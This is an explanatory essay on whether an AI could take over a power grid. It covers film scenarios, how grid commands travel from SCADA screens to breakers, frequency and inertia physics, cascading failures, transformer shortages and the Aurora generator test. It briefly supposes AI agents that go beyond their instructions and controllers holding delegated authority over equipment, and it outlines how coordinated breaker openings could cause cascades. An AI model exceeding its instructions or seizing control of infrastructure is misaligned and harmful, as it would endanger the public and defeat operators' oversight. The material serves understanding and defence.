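# Could an AI system take over the power grid or a human nervous system?

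## The fictional scenario and how a power grid is actually controlled

In a common science fiction plot, a computer program takes control of the electricity supply, or of weapons, and keeps control against its builders' wishes. Less often, the machine takes over the human body through the nerves. Ministers and grid companies now discuss something close to the first plot, because they believe artificial intelligence makes it easier to find weak points in the software that runs equipment. The stories and these concerns share a vocabulary, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the plot an engineer would consider realistic.

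### What the machines do in the stories

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a supercomputer inside the Rocky Mountains control of its nuclear weapons. The computer has its own reactor, so nobody can shut off its power. It discovers a Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the line between the machines, each machine fires a missile, and the governments restore the line. Later they try to overload the computer and secretly disarm the missiles, but both attempts fail.

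In *WarGames* (1983), military engineers put a computer in charge of missile launches because too many officers refuse to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager looking for computer games dials into it and starts a simulated war, which it cannot tell from a real one. The computer fills the generals' screens with false Soviet attacks and then tries to guess the launch codes. Shutting it down would not help, because the missiles would then launch.

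*Live Free or Die Hard* (2007) is the closest film to the power grid scenario, but its villain is a person, a former Defense Department programmer whose crew attacks transport, the stock market and then the utilities. Even in this film, the attackers send a team to a power facility in West Virginia, and the Eastern Seaboard loses power only when the villain diverts natural gas to the site and blows it up. *The Matrix* (1999) depicts a takeover of the human nervous system. Its machines grow people in pods, run cables into their bodies, feed them a simulated world and live off their bioelectric energy.

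Take away the characters and a takeover needs four things to be true:

1. Access: the software reaches the computers that operate the equipment.
2. Obedience: the equipment carries out the software's commands.
3. Effect: those commands do something large in the physical world.
4. Duration: the effect lasts, because people cannot win back control or cannot quickly repair the damage.

The probability that all the claims hold is the probability of access, times the probability of obedience given access, and so on down the list, so each added claim can only lower it. A large blackout requires access, obedience and effect. A takeover in the films' sense also requires duration, which can come about in two ways that people often confuse. The software may keep control while the operators fight to get it back, as Colossus does. Or it may damage heavy equipment, such as a transformer, that stays broken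 even after the software loses control.

Real events match some of the claims but not others. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reported that suspected Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. That is a long outage for a power plant, but one plant provides only a small part of a country's supply, so the case is some evidence for the claim about duration and little for the claim about effect.

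### From the generator to the socket

Electricity leaves a large power station through a transformer that raises its voltage, which reduces the energy lost as heat in the lines. The power a line carries is roughly its voltage times its current, while the power it loses as heat is the square of the current times the line's resistance, so doubling the voltage for the same power halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter. Britain's transmission network, the long-distance part of the grid, runs at up to 400,000 volts. Nearer the customers, substations (fenced yards or buildings full of transformers and switches) lower the voltage in stages and pass the power to a distribution network, which delivers it to homes at about 230 volts. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect at various points, many of them on the distribution network.

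Power lines store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, keeps them matched by forecasting demand and instructing power stations to produce more or less. National Grid, a private company, owns and operates the transmission network in England and Wales, other companies own Scotland's, regional firms run the distribution networks, and the generators belong to many different owners with their own control rooms. Control is divided further in the mainland United States, which has three largely separate grids, more than sixty balancing authorities and about three thousand utilities. Many of the commands that control a national grid are therefore messages from one company to another. When NESO instructs a gas-fired station to produce more power, the owner's staff or software adjusts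 the turbine.

Each of these firms has two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) consists of the office computers and networks that handle data such as email, billing and documents. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and operate physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. A complete set of OT that runs one physical operation, such as a substation, is called an industrial control system.

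Some OT sits beside the machinery. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors, runs its program and adjusts the machinery, repeating this loop many times a second. Substations often use a similar device, the remote terminal unit, which mainly passes measurements to a control room and commands back to the equipment. A protection relay opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when it measures a dangerous condition, such as the rush of current when a tree falls on a line. It acts without waiting for the control room because a person would take too long. Operators in the control room monitor and command remote equipment using software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

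The attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 targeted this kind of equipment. At renewable-energy facilities, the attackers tried to destroy remote terminal units, protection relays and components of the operators' screens, according to Computer Weekly's *Russia's cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert*. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in mid-January that the transmission networks had never been under threat. Tusk had every reason to reassure people, but a wind farm's control equipment and the control room of the high-voltage network are in fact different systems, usually run by different companies.

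### One command, from screen to breaker

Suppose a transmission company must switch off a line to repair it. Planners check by computer that the neighbouring lines can carry the extra load, then agree on a date. On the day, a control engineer finds the right breaker on a SCADA screen and selects it. In many systems, the engineer can confirm the order to open the breaker only after the substation reports back which one the engineer has selected.

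The order travels over the company's communication lines to the remote terminal unit in the substation. Local logic checks a few conditions, including whether someone on site has switched the breaker to manual, which blocks remote orders. If nothing blocks the order, current flows through a small coil, the coil releases a latch, and a charged spring or another store of energy forces the breaker's contacts apart. This takes a few hundredths of a second. Auxiliary contacts report the new position, and the symbol on the engineer's screen changes. The engineer opens the breaker at the far end of the line in the same way. Before anyone touches the line, a crew goes out, opens a second set of switches, connects the line to earth and locks everything in place, because the symbol on the screen is not enough to show that the line is safe.

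No step in this chain checks why the order was given. Anyone or anything that can issue a valid order from the right place has the operator's control over that breaker, whether it is the engineer, an intruder at the engineer's desk or a program. This makes obedience, the least dramatic of the four claims, in some respects the easiest to believe. Its limits are in the substation, where some conditions do not depend on the control room. A padlock, for example, cannot be removed over the network.

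Control is divided along this chain, so capturing any one computer would not give control of a country's electricity. NESO's systems instruct generators but do not open suburban breakers, and National Grid's SCADA opens transmission breakers but does not start other companies' gas turbines. Protection relays act on their own measurements whatever the control rooms do. To control the whole grid, a program would have to control dozens of separately owned systems at once, running on equipment made by many manufacturers over several decades.

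Divided control still leaves shared weaknesses. A single transmission control centre can reach breakers at many substations, and unrelated companies may use the same supplier's software or the same model of relay. A flaw in a shared product can affect several companies' equipment, while a captured control room gives access only to equipment under one owner. Divided control makes the film scenario, in which someone blacks out a continent from one keyboard, very hard to believe. How much damage a smaller number of failures could do depends more on frequency, protection and restart than on ownership.

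### How far the office is from the control room

Office staff open messages from strangers all day, so their computers should be kept separate from the systems that control breakers. Oil Review's *ШІ прискорює пошук вразливостей енергосистеми для малих хакерських груп* (2026), a Ukrainian trade report on British energy policy, explains that a breach of the corporate network can leak data, while a breach of the control network can stop equipment or leave dispatchers unable to control it. Companies therefore put firewalls and a buffer network between IT and OT, give staff separate accounts for each, and sometimes install devices that let data flow outward only. Few achieve complete separation, because the billing department wants meter readings, maintenance planners want to know how hard a transformer has been working, and manufacturers want to service their products remotely.

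London Loves Business, summarising a *Financial Times* interview with Zoë Yujnovich, the chief executive of National Grid, reports that the company keeps the systems controlling the transmission network separate from its wider IT. If a phishing message infected her own laptop, she said, the infection was "not going to find a way into the control system". She also thought that attackers were gaining ground ("It feels like the offensive capability's moving faster"), which the article connects with AI. She thought three days should be enough to repair the damage from even an extreme attack.

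Her reassurance covers only attacks that begin with a malicious email to an employee. It does not cover a supplier with its own connection, a contractor who carries a laptop into a substation, or the many generators that National Grid does not own. Outsiders also cannot easily check it. When the newspaper asked about incidents involving the company's subsea cables, Yujnovich first said she did not know, then said the next day that it would not be appropriate to discuss the matter publicly, which may be sensible. If correct, the three-day figure would largely answer the claim about duration for Britain, but it is an estimate from an interview, and the report of it mentions no test or calculation.

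### Tool, agent and controller

"AI attacks the grid" can describe three quite different situations, and the four claims look different in each.

A human attacker may use AI as a tool. Oil Review reports that Britain's energy minister, Michael Shanks, warned on 17 July 2026 that AI lets fairly small hacking groups discover vulnerabilities that once took a state's resources, and sometimes years of work, to find. People would still supply the motives and choose the targets, but more of them could gain access. The report names no small group that has done this, so the minister's statement is better evidence of what the government fears than of what has happened.

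AI may also be an agent that goes beyond its instructions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It goes beyond its instructions when it takes steps that the people who deployed it did not ask for and would not have approved. This can happen without malice. For example, the computer in *WarGames* is playing a game to the end, and its designers never gave it a way to tell the game from a war. Such an agent still has to get from wherever it runs to the grid's OT, past the same firewalls as any human intruder.

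The AI may also be a controller that the operators installed themselves to forecast, advise or move equipment directly. In that case it already has access, and the equipment already responds to its commands. A firewall can't stop software that is already inside it, so the risk depends on how much authority the operators have handed over and whether they can take it back. The best-known takeover stories are at least as much about delegation as about hacking. *Colossus* and *WarGames* both begin with a government giving a machine control of its weapons.

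These situations can overlap. An intruder might take over a controller that a utility installed, and a criminal's agent might do more than the criminal wanted. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Police can arrest a hacker, and another state can threaten retaliation. A developer can restrict what an agent has access to. An engineer who installs a controller can send its output to a screen instead of a breaker.

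### From Camp David to "cyber-doom"

*WarGames* is the best-documented case of fiction influencing policy in this area. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* combines the memories of people involved with extracts from *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Four days later, in a White House meeting, he retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. Vessey told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than he had thought. After fifteen months of memos and working groups, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems, on 17 September 1984. Congress showed clips of the film in hearings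 on the first federal anti-hacking laws.

The sequence of events looks solid. A *New York Times* account, quoted in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016), cites interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library as its sources. The many retellings add less support than their number suggests, since at least two of them, New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* and one from the Modern War Institute at West Point, take the story from Kaplan. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room at Camp David, told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films to enjoy them, not to have his thinking changed. His flat denial, however, concerns Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, so it does little to weaken the account of the computer directive.

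How much the film caused is less clear. Vessey's staff got their answer quickly because some officials already knew it. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the Defense Department about intrusion for years before he advised the screenwriters. He told them that supposedly isolated military computers could often be reached from outside, because the people who used them left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. Reagan had not heard this warning until he saw the film. Judging by its title and the passages Kaplan quotes, the directive dealt with the same problem of access, including eavesdropping and break-ins, rather than with computers that start wars.

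Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, has studied what happens when officials themselves tell such stories. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) defines cyber-doom scenarios as hypothetical stories about the impact of a cyberattack, told as cautionary tales. In one of his examples, from 1994, the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who claimed he could shut down America with a million dollars and twenty people. In another, from a 2010 book by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, an attack wrecks or disrupts all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands.

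Lawson sees these scenarios as a new form of an old fear of runaway technology. A century ago Americans worried that "wire devils" would use the telegraph to crash the economy. In 1925 the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart compared a modern nation's networks to a nervous system exposed to air attack, so the comparison between a grid and a body is also old. Air power theorists promised quick paralysis and quick victory, but neither came. Lawson adds that disaster research does not support the claim that infrastructure failure leads to social collapse, and that constant talk of doom pushes governments towards militarised and centralised control. The journal version of *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, which Lawson published in 2013, calls the scenarios unrealistic.

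This research can support only a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Lawson assumes for the sake of argument that a cyberattack could disrupt critical infrastructure on a mass scale, and he asks what society would do next. His history is therefore relevant to the aftermath of a blackout, but offers little evidence about access, obedience or the blackout's size. He also wrote before the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid and long before AI agents, and the fact that something has not happened yet is somewhat weaker evidence once the means of doing it have changed.

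There is also a case on the other side. Lawson's paper opens with a quotation from the security scholar Myriam Dunn Cavelty on the need to steer between "hysterical doomsday scenarios and uninformed complacency". In *Automation, Autonomy & Megacities 2025*, Bochman and Assante (2017) of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, called their own imagined crises in several world cities "very plausible" and said much of what happens in them was already possible. They know the equipment far better than most novelists, but people who have written a scenario are not the best judges of how likely it is. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, an essay from the think tank CSIS, argues that frightening people into action was "possibly a reasonable strategy" two decades ago but no longer is.

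The most practical argument against dismissing the threat is that defences take time to prepare. Computer Weekly reports that after the Polish attacks, Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told utilities that defensive measures need careful preparation and "cannot be improvised under pressure". A utility that waits for proof of a severe threat before it plans will be planning during the attack. This argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on civilisational collapse, because a blackout of a few days is bad enough to prepare for.

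Lawson, the sceptic, and Shanks, the worried minister, differ less on what to build than their rhetoric suggests. Lawson recommended resilience and decentralisation in 2011. Shanks, according to Oil Review, now presents community generation and local balancing of supply and demand as an alternative to complete dependence on the national grid. However, decentralisation also gives attackers more targets, as the Polish attack showed. Every new wind farm or solar park adds a site with a remote terminal unit, a set of relays and an operator's screen, and its owner seldom has security staff comparable to National Grid's.

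## What physics and protection equipment allow software to do to a grid

Software, however capable, can change the physical world only through equipment built to respond to it. A program can open a circuit breaker, for example, only if someone has wired the breaker to accept remote commands. On a power grid, software can open and close switches, raise or lower the output of generators, adjust the voltage at some transformers and change the settings of automatic devices. Everything else that happens in a blackout results from physics and from machines reacting to their own measurements.

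### Why a program cannot travel through a power cord

An AI system could not travel through its server's power cord into a protection relay, even though the grid that powers the server also runs through every substation. To move between two machines, a program needs a sender that turns it into a signal, a receiver that turns the signal back into data, and software on the receiving machine that stores and runs that data. Unlike a network port, a power inlet isn't connected to any of these.

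*PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018), a paper on leaking data through power lines, describes how electricity changes form as it enters a modern computer. The current passes through fuses and a filter, then a rectifier turns it from alternating to direct current, and further stages convert it to the voltages the chips need. A violent disturbance on the mains might crash the computer or burn out its power supply, but it would not install any software. Substation relays are usually one step further from the mains, because they run on batteries that a charger keeps full.

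A relay also measures the voltage and current on the line it protects, and a digital relay converts these measurements into numbers. Its program does arithmetic on the numbers but does not run them as instructions. An abnormal enough current could therefore make the relay open its breaker, as it does in any fault, but could not load new software.

Power-line communication is a near exception. It sends data over electrical wiring as a faint high-frequency signal on top of the power, and some electricity meters, home networks and high-voltage lines use it. Guri and colleagues point out that it needs special modems at both ends. A relay without one therefore cannot receive the signal. If a relay does have one, its owner has to guard it like any other network connection.

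The *PowerHammer* experiments come closer to the film version, but they sent data out of a computer, whereas a takeover would require sending it in. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel first installed malware on the computer. The malware switched the processor between busy and idle, which varied the computer's power draw, and a probe clamped around the power cable picked up the data from those variations. From a desktop PC, the probe received 1,000 bits per second without errors. At the building's main electrical panel, where other appliances add noise, it received 10 bits per second, with about 4% of them wrong. At that speed, a one-megabyte file takes more than nine days. From a small low-power computer, the probe received only about 10 bits per second, even on the computer's own cable.

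This is enough to leak a password but not to control anything, and the attacker must first infect the computer and plant the probe. Guri and colleagues also list BitWhisper, a related technique in which two neighbouring computers exchange data by heating up and reading their own temperature sensors. BitWhisper can carry a message into an isolated machine, but only if that machine already runs software written to look for it.

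Malware can still reach isolated equipment. It has entered isolated networks before through suppliers, insiders and deceived employees, as the paper notes, but not through the power cord.

### Frequency, and how much generation an attacker would have to remove

In an alternating-current grid, the current repeatedly reverses direction, completing 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. This rate is the grid's frequency, and it depends on how fast conventional generators spin. All the generators on one connected grid turn in step, and their speed stays constant if they supply exactly as much power as customers draw. If a power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power for a moment. The missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators, which slows them down. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National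 Renewable Energy Laboratory, therefore treats frequency as a measure of the balance between supply and demand.

Inertia is the energy stored in spinning generators, which slows any change in grid frequency. Engineers usually express it as an inertia constant, H, the number of seconds a generator could deliver its full rated power from its rotation alone. Denholm and colleagues give a typical range of 2 to 7 seconds. A 1 GW generator with H = 4 seconds stores 4 gigawatt-seconds, enough to run an average American household for more than a month. A national grid can use very little of this energy, because automatic systems start disconnecting customers when generators have slowed by around 1%. Stored energy varies with the square of the speed, so a 1% slowdown releases only about 2% of it.

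The same square law gives the speed of the fall. Near normal frequency, each 1% drop in frequency releases 2% of the stored energy, and the stored energy is H times the total rating of the machines. Setting the rate of release equal to the missing power gives

df/dt = (ΔP × f0) / (2 × H × S)

where df/dt is the initial rate of change of frequency in hertz (Hz) per second, ΔP is the sudden gap between generation and demand in gigawatts, f0 is the normal frequency, H is the average inertia constant in seconds, and S is the combined rating of the connected spinning machines in gigawatts (strictly, gigavolt-amperes). If generation disappears, the frequency falls at this rate. If demand disappears, it rises.

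Take a 50 Hz system of 300 GW, roughly the scale of mainland Europe, with H = 5 seconds. Suppose it suddenly loses 3 GW, the output of about three large nuclear reactors:

(3 × 50) / (2 × 5 × 300) = 0.05 Hz per second

Now take an island with 5 GW of generators and H = 4 seconds, which loses 0.5 GW:

(0.5 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 5) = 0.625, or about 0.6 Hz per second

In mainland Europe, grids start disconnecting customers automatically when the frequency falls to 49 Hz. If nothing else responded, the frequency would reach that level in 20 seconds on the large system and 1.6 seconds on the island. A turbine on the large system would have plenty of time to open its valves, but on the island the valves would barely have started moving.

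The large system lost six times as much power as the island, but that was only 1% of its generation, compared with 10% for the island. To make the large system's frequency fall as fast as the island's, an attacker would have to remove 37.5 GW almost simultaneously, which means dozens of big power stations with different owners. Denholm and colleagues note that the western American grid is more than twice the size of the Texan one, but the largest sudden accidental loss its operators plan for is about the same, so it has more time to respond. On frequency alone, a continental grid is a very hard target, much harder than a small island grid.

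The paper's worked example shows how the time available depends on the size of the loss. When a 60 Hz system with thirty identical 1 GW generators loses one of them, the frequency starts to fall at 0.26 Hz per second, which agrees with the formula. It reaches the disconnection threshold of 59.5 Hz in about two seconds. A 2 GW loss leaves about one second, and a 0.5 GW loss leaves more than six. Halving the loss from 1 GW to 0.5 GW more than doubles the time because many industrial motors draw less power as they slow. In the 1 GW case, this effect alone covers about 0.3 GW of the loss by the time the frequency reaches 59.6 Hz.

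The formula leaves out this response from demand, as well as reserves, because it describes only the first instant. It also treats the whole grid as one spinning machine, when the generators nearest the failure slow down first and the lines around it take on extra power that they may be unable to carry. The most important omission is voltage, which has to stay within limits in every district separately, and a surplus in one region can do little for a shortage several hundred kilometres away. A grid can have ample generation and an almost steady frequency while its voltage goes out of control, as happened before the Iberian blackout of April 2025. A slow fall in frequency is therefore good evidence that a grid will survive the loss of a power station, but not that it will survive attackers who choose where to strike.

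### What responds, from the first instant onwards

Inertia is the grid's first response to a failure. *Inertia in the NEM explained* (2023), from Australia's energy market operator, AEMO, describes this response as instantaneous and inherent in the physics of the rotating machine. No sensor has to detect the failure, and no computer has to order the response. Denholm and colleagues add that a generator's operator cannot change its inertia while it stays synchronised to the grid. An intruder in the control room would have the same limit. Software can remove inertia from a grid by disconnecting generators, but it cannot switch off the inertia of a generator that remains connected.

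Automatic reserves then respond within seconds. A governor on each generator measures its speed and lets in more steam, gas or water when the speed drops. Governors were once purely mechanical, but electronic sensors have mostly replaced the mechanical ones. The generator also needs room to increase its output, so some plants must run below full power all day in case another plant fails. Over the following seconds and minutes, the grid operator signals selected plants to produce more and bring the frequency back to normal. Software now takes part in both steps, and someone who controlled it could withhold a plant's reserve or move its output the wrong way. They would have to do this at many plants, because operators spread reserves widely.

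Wind farms, solar farms and batteries complicate this order. They connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that have no heavy rotating mass tied to the grid's frequency and so do not inherently supply inertia. *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs*, a white paper from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for North American grids, explains that when inertia falls, frequency initially changes faster, so energy must be injected faster. Denholm and colleagues say that inverters can respond many times faster than steam valves, and that Texas kept its grid reliable in 2019 while wind supplied a record 58% of its power at one moment. They conclude that declining inertia is not a great obstacle to wind and solar power in most of the United States.

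That conclusion seems well founded for ordinary equipment failures, but deliberate attacks raise a different problem. Anyone who can reprogram an inverter can change how it responds. As inverters replace spinning generators, the grid's response in the first seconds after a disturbance depends less on the mass of the machines and more on software. The grid may well cope better with a failed power station while having more equipment that an intruder could reprogram.

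If the reserves are too slow or too small, relays that measure frequency automatically begin load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to save the rest of the grid. Denholm and colleagues put the first threshold at 59.3 Hz in Texas and 59.5 Hz in most of the country, both about 1% below normal. If frequency keeps falling, the relays disconnect more customers until demand matches what the remaining generators can supply or, in the extreme case, the whole grid shuts down. Too much generation is also dangerous, so generators in the western United States start to disconnect at 60.5 Hz.

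A grid may also separate into islands, regions that are disconnected from one another and run at their own frequencies. Some operators plan where this should happen, but more often the lines between regions trip one after another and islands form wherever the connections happen to break. An island with roughly as much generation as demand can survive. One with too little generation must shed more customers, and one with too much must shed generators. Either may go dark within seconds. This follows from the formula, because a 5 GW region that breaks away from a 300 GW system loses nearly all of the inertia that had been protecting it.

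### How protection limits damage and spreads blackouts

A short circuit can drive many times the normal current through a transformer, and the heat and magnetic forces can ruin it within seconds. Protection relays prevent this by disconnecting the transformer almost at once. Because of them, most faults only leave a few customers without power for an hour. Relays also severely limit what an attacker can do with commands alone, since a working relay will disconnect equipment before most harmful commands can destroy it.

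The same relays can spread a blackout. Suppose three identical lines carry 1,200 megawatts into a region, 400 on each, and each can safely carry 700. If one line trips, the other two carry 600 each and no more lines trip. If a second trips, the last line has to carry all 1,200. It overheats and sags, its relay opens the breaker, and the region loses its whole supply from that direction. Every relay has acted correctly, because each uses local measurements to protect its own line and doesn't account for the effect on the region. Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which each disconnection overloads or destabilises what remains.

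Power stations can add to the cascade. Their protection equipment disconnects them when voltage or frequency leaves a safe range, because a turbine running at the wrong speed can vibrate until its blades crack. This protects the plant but removes generation when supply is shortest.

Grid operators plan for this by running the network so that losing any one line, transformer or generator does not overload another, as with the first of the three lines above. Two failures at once are much rarer in ordinary operation, and operators prepare for only some of the possible pairs. An attacker who controls several breakers, however, can open them together at a time when demand is high or other equipment is out for repair. A cascade could then cause a far larger blackout than opening those breakers would cause alone, but it would be hard to predict and might just as easily stop after the second breaker.

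The age of this protection equipment determines how much of it software can reach. In an electromechanical relay, the line's current turns a disc or pulls on a metal arm, so there is nothing to reprogram. Most relays that utilities install today are digital. In these, a microprocessor compares the measurements with stored settings, which engineers can often change remotely over a network. Many load-shedding relays and most modern governors are digital too.

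Some protection works without any software. Fuses melt, surge arresters conduct lightning to earth, valves release pressure from an overheating transformer, and a float switch in the transformer's oil trips when gas collects. An intruder cannot reprogram any of these over a network. However, they protect individual pieces of equipment and don't balance the grid, so they make lasting damage less likely but do little to prevent a large blackout.

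An intruder who controlled a digital relay could open a breaker unnecessarily, causing an outage that would last until someone closed the breaker. The intruder could also stop the relay from opening the breaker when it should, leaving the equipment exposed to the next fault. Damage would then be possible but not certain, because it would still take a harmful event, and utilities usually install backup relays for important equipment. Deliberate commands can be that event, as American researchers showed in the Aurora generator test of 2007. Lasting damage is therefore harder to cause than an outage and usually requires several safeguards to fail together.

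### From minutes to years

If nothing is broken, an operator can close a tripped breaker within minutes, once someone has checked that the line is safe. If an attacker has disabled the remote controls, a crew has to drive to the substation and close the breaker by hand, which takes hours when there are many substations and few crews.

A grid that has gone completely dark is harder to restore, because most large power stations need electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and control systems that start them. In a black start, operators restart the grid from power stations that need no outside electricity, such as a hydroelectric plant with a small diesel generator to open its gates. That station sends power along a line to start a second station, and operators reconnect customers one district at a time to keep supply and demand in balance.

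The frequency formula shows why operators restore power slowly. If the restarted part of the grid has 1 GW of generators with H = 4 seconds, reconnecting a district that draws 50 MW makes the frequency start to fall at about 0.3 Hz per second. On the 300 GW system, the same district would barely change the frequency. The district may also draw more than it did before the blackout, since its refrigerators and heaters all switch on together. Reconnecting too much at once can black out the island again, forcing operators to start over. Operators must also closely match the voltages and frequencies of separate islands before joining them.

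Restoration takes from several hours to several days. Britain's restoration standard requires NESO to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. The three-day estimate from National Grid's chief executive is consistent with this, because the standard sets a maximum. Both figures depend on the heavy equipment being intact and on operators having control systems and telephones they can trust.

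If large transformers were damaged, recovery could take years rather than days. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, puts the wait for a new transformer at two to four years, compared with months as recently as 2020. One American factory was quoting five years. MRO's *Material and Equipment Unavailability*, from the organisation that oversees grid reliability in the middle of North America, reports that waits for large substation transformers rose from one or two years before 2020 to more than five in 2024. The International Energy Agency surveyed leading companies and found that waits had reached up to four years and that the average had almost doubled since 2021.

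Commercial figures are somewhat lower. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* gives an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the transmission network. ColoradoBiz reports that the wait for those connecting units had passed 160 weeks by early 2026. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives only a lower bound of 24 months for the largest transformers. The figures differ partly because they cover different sizes and countries, and partly because some are averages and others are worst cases. They are also not fully independent, since both NIAC and the National Law Review draw on surveys by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. Two to four years is a fair summary of the wait for a large unit, with five at the slow end.

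Keeping a spare for every large power transformer is difficult, although it would solve the problem. Pereira (2026) says in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* that manufacturers build only about 1.3 of them per design, so a spare made for one site often does not suit another. The largest weigh around 400 tons and are difficult to transport. The United States has few factories that make them and, according to the National Law Review, only one producer of the special steel in their cores.

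Official sources express concern about the reserve of large transformers but give less information about its size. GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, found that utilities and the Energy Department had trouble ensuring there were enough large transformers in use and in reserve. Utilities named supply constraints as the most pressing difficulty. A mandatory American planning standard, which MRO describes, requires utilities to plan for outages of equipment that takes a long time to replace, and the plan may rely on spares that several companies share. Sharing works well when one company loses one transformer, but badly if an attack destroys transformers at several companies in the same week. The standard does not establish how many they could replace at once.

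The US government is trying to enlarge the supply of grid equipment. On 30 October 2026, the Energy Department offered $237 million for this, including $50 million to repair and reuse retired equipment such as transformers and circuit breakers (Legal 500, *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains*, 2026). The department expects to make the awards in September 2027, so the programme won't add to the stock of spares before then.

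Even if a new transformer takes four years to arrive, a blackout need not last that long. The four-year wait is for ordinary orders. In an emergency, a utility might borrow a spare, move a transformer from a less important site or persuade another customer to give up a place in the queue. It can also route power around the missing transformer. Operators plan for the loss of any single transformer, so losing one may not cause a blackout at all. The danger is losing many in the same region at once. The region might then have enough power for hospitals and water pumps but have to ration everyone else's for months. That would be serious, but it would not leave a program in control of anything.

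The frequency falls at the same rate whether a storm, a worn-out part or an intruder disconnects the 3 GW, so these calculations can't show how likely an intruder is to reach the equipment and disconnect it. That likelihood depends on the network links, passwords, suppliers and staff of particular companies, and on whether their relays respond to bad commands as documented.

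## Tests on real machines and simulations of whole grids

Researchers can find out whether a bad command damages equipment by sending one to a machine they are willing to lose. Such a test can prove that damage is possible, but only for that machine under the test conditions. They can't run this kind of test on a national grid, so they use computer models to estimate how much power an attacker would have to control to cause a large blackout. These estimates depend heavily on how the modellers represent protection equipment.

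### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used a circuit breaker to destroy a diesel generator as part of a project called Aurora. They wanted to find out whether a cyberattack could physically damage important equipment, not just switch it off.

Once a breaker disconnects a generator, the machine drifts out of step with the rest of the grid. If the breaker reconnects it while it is out of step, the grid abruptly forces it back. According to *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), a report from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, the mismatch drives a current through the machine and puts a sudden twisting force on its shaft. The Idaho researchers reconnected their generator out of step several times before it failed.

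In a previously classified video that CNN obtained, the generator shakes and smokes. According to Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*, a trade blog post, the smoke appeared when the diesel engine seized and destroyed the coupling that joined it to the generator. The laboratory scrapped the whole unit. For this one machine, the test confirmed three of the four claims behind a takeover: the equipment followed commands, the effect was physical, and the damage was permanent.

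The Aurora test assumed that an attacker could gain access. SEL, a manufacturer of protection relays, attributes the vulnerability to an attacker's potential ability to reach key protection and control systems, which the researchers already had. Control Global notes that the test was not an attack over the internet. A later post, *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), disputes a *Wired* article that said thirty lines of code destroyed the generator. The post argues that the damage required no code because the breaker's movements caused it. EPRI likewise says that a switching mistake could cause the same damage as a hacker. This makes the physical result more convincing, but the test doesn't show how easily a human or an AI could break in.

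Engineers also disagree about how realistic the test was. Power stations normally use a device that stops a generator's breaker from closing unless the generator is in step with the grid, and a test with this device switched off would be much weaker evidence. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability* says that relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and did not disable any such equipment, but it also says that there is little public information about what happened. One of its four authors, the consultant Joe Weiss, also writes the Control Global blog, and two others worked for utilities that were trying out a hardware fix. They may well be right, but their accounts are not independent.

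The machine was small. Its maker rated it at 2.8 megavolt-amperes for heavy duty, or at most about 2.8 megawatts, while a large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts. CNN's sources said the same attack could work on huge generators, and the physics applies to them too, but the laboratory did not test one. An attacker would have to disable more than a thousand machines of this size to remove 3 GW from a grid. If an attacker could repeat the attack at many large stations, the permanent damage would matter more than the lost power. Some experts told CNN that a coordinated attack could cause damage that takes months to fix.

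### What the industry changed

NERC, the North American reliability body, first notified the industry of the problem in June 2007. In October 2010 it issued a fuller recommendation and required companies (nearly 1,900 of them, according to EPRI) to report their progress by December and then every six months until they had dealt with the problem. Slides that the transmission company ATC (2011) prepared for its customers describe the two remedies. Companies could design protection that detects and prevents even a single out-of-step reconnection, or they could restrict electronic and physical access to the devices that operate the breakers.

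Tim Roxey of NERC told SC Magazine that the measures would prevent a successful attack or make one much less likely, if companies put them in place properly. But companies were only required to report, not to install anything. When the Power Magazine article appeared, only two utilities were installing the hardware it recommended, although each device cost less than a few thousand dollars. The article cites the regulations as part of the reason, since a utility that installed the device could bring more of its substations under mandatory security rules and audits.

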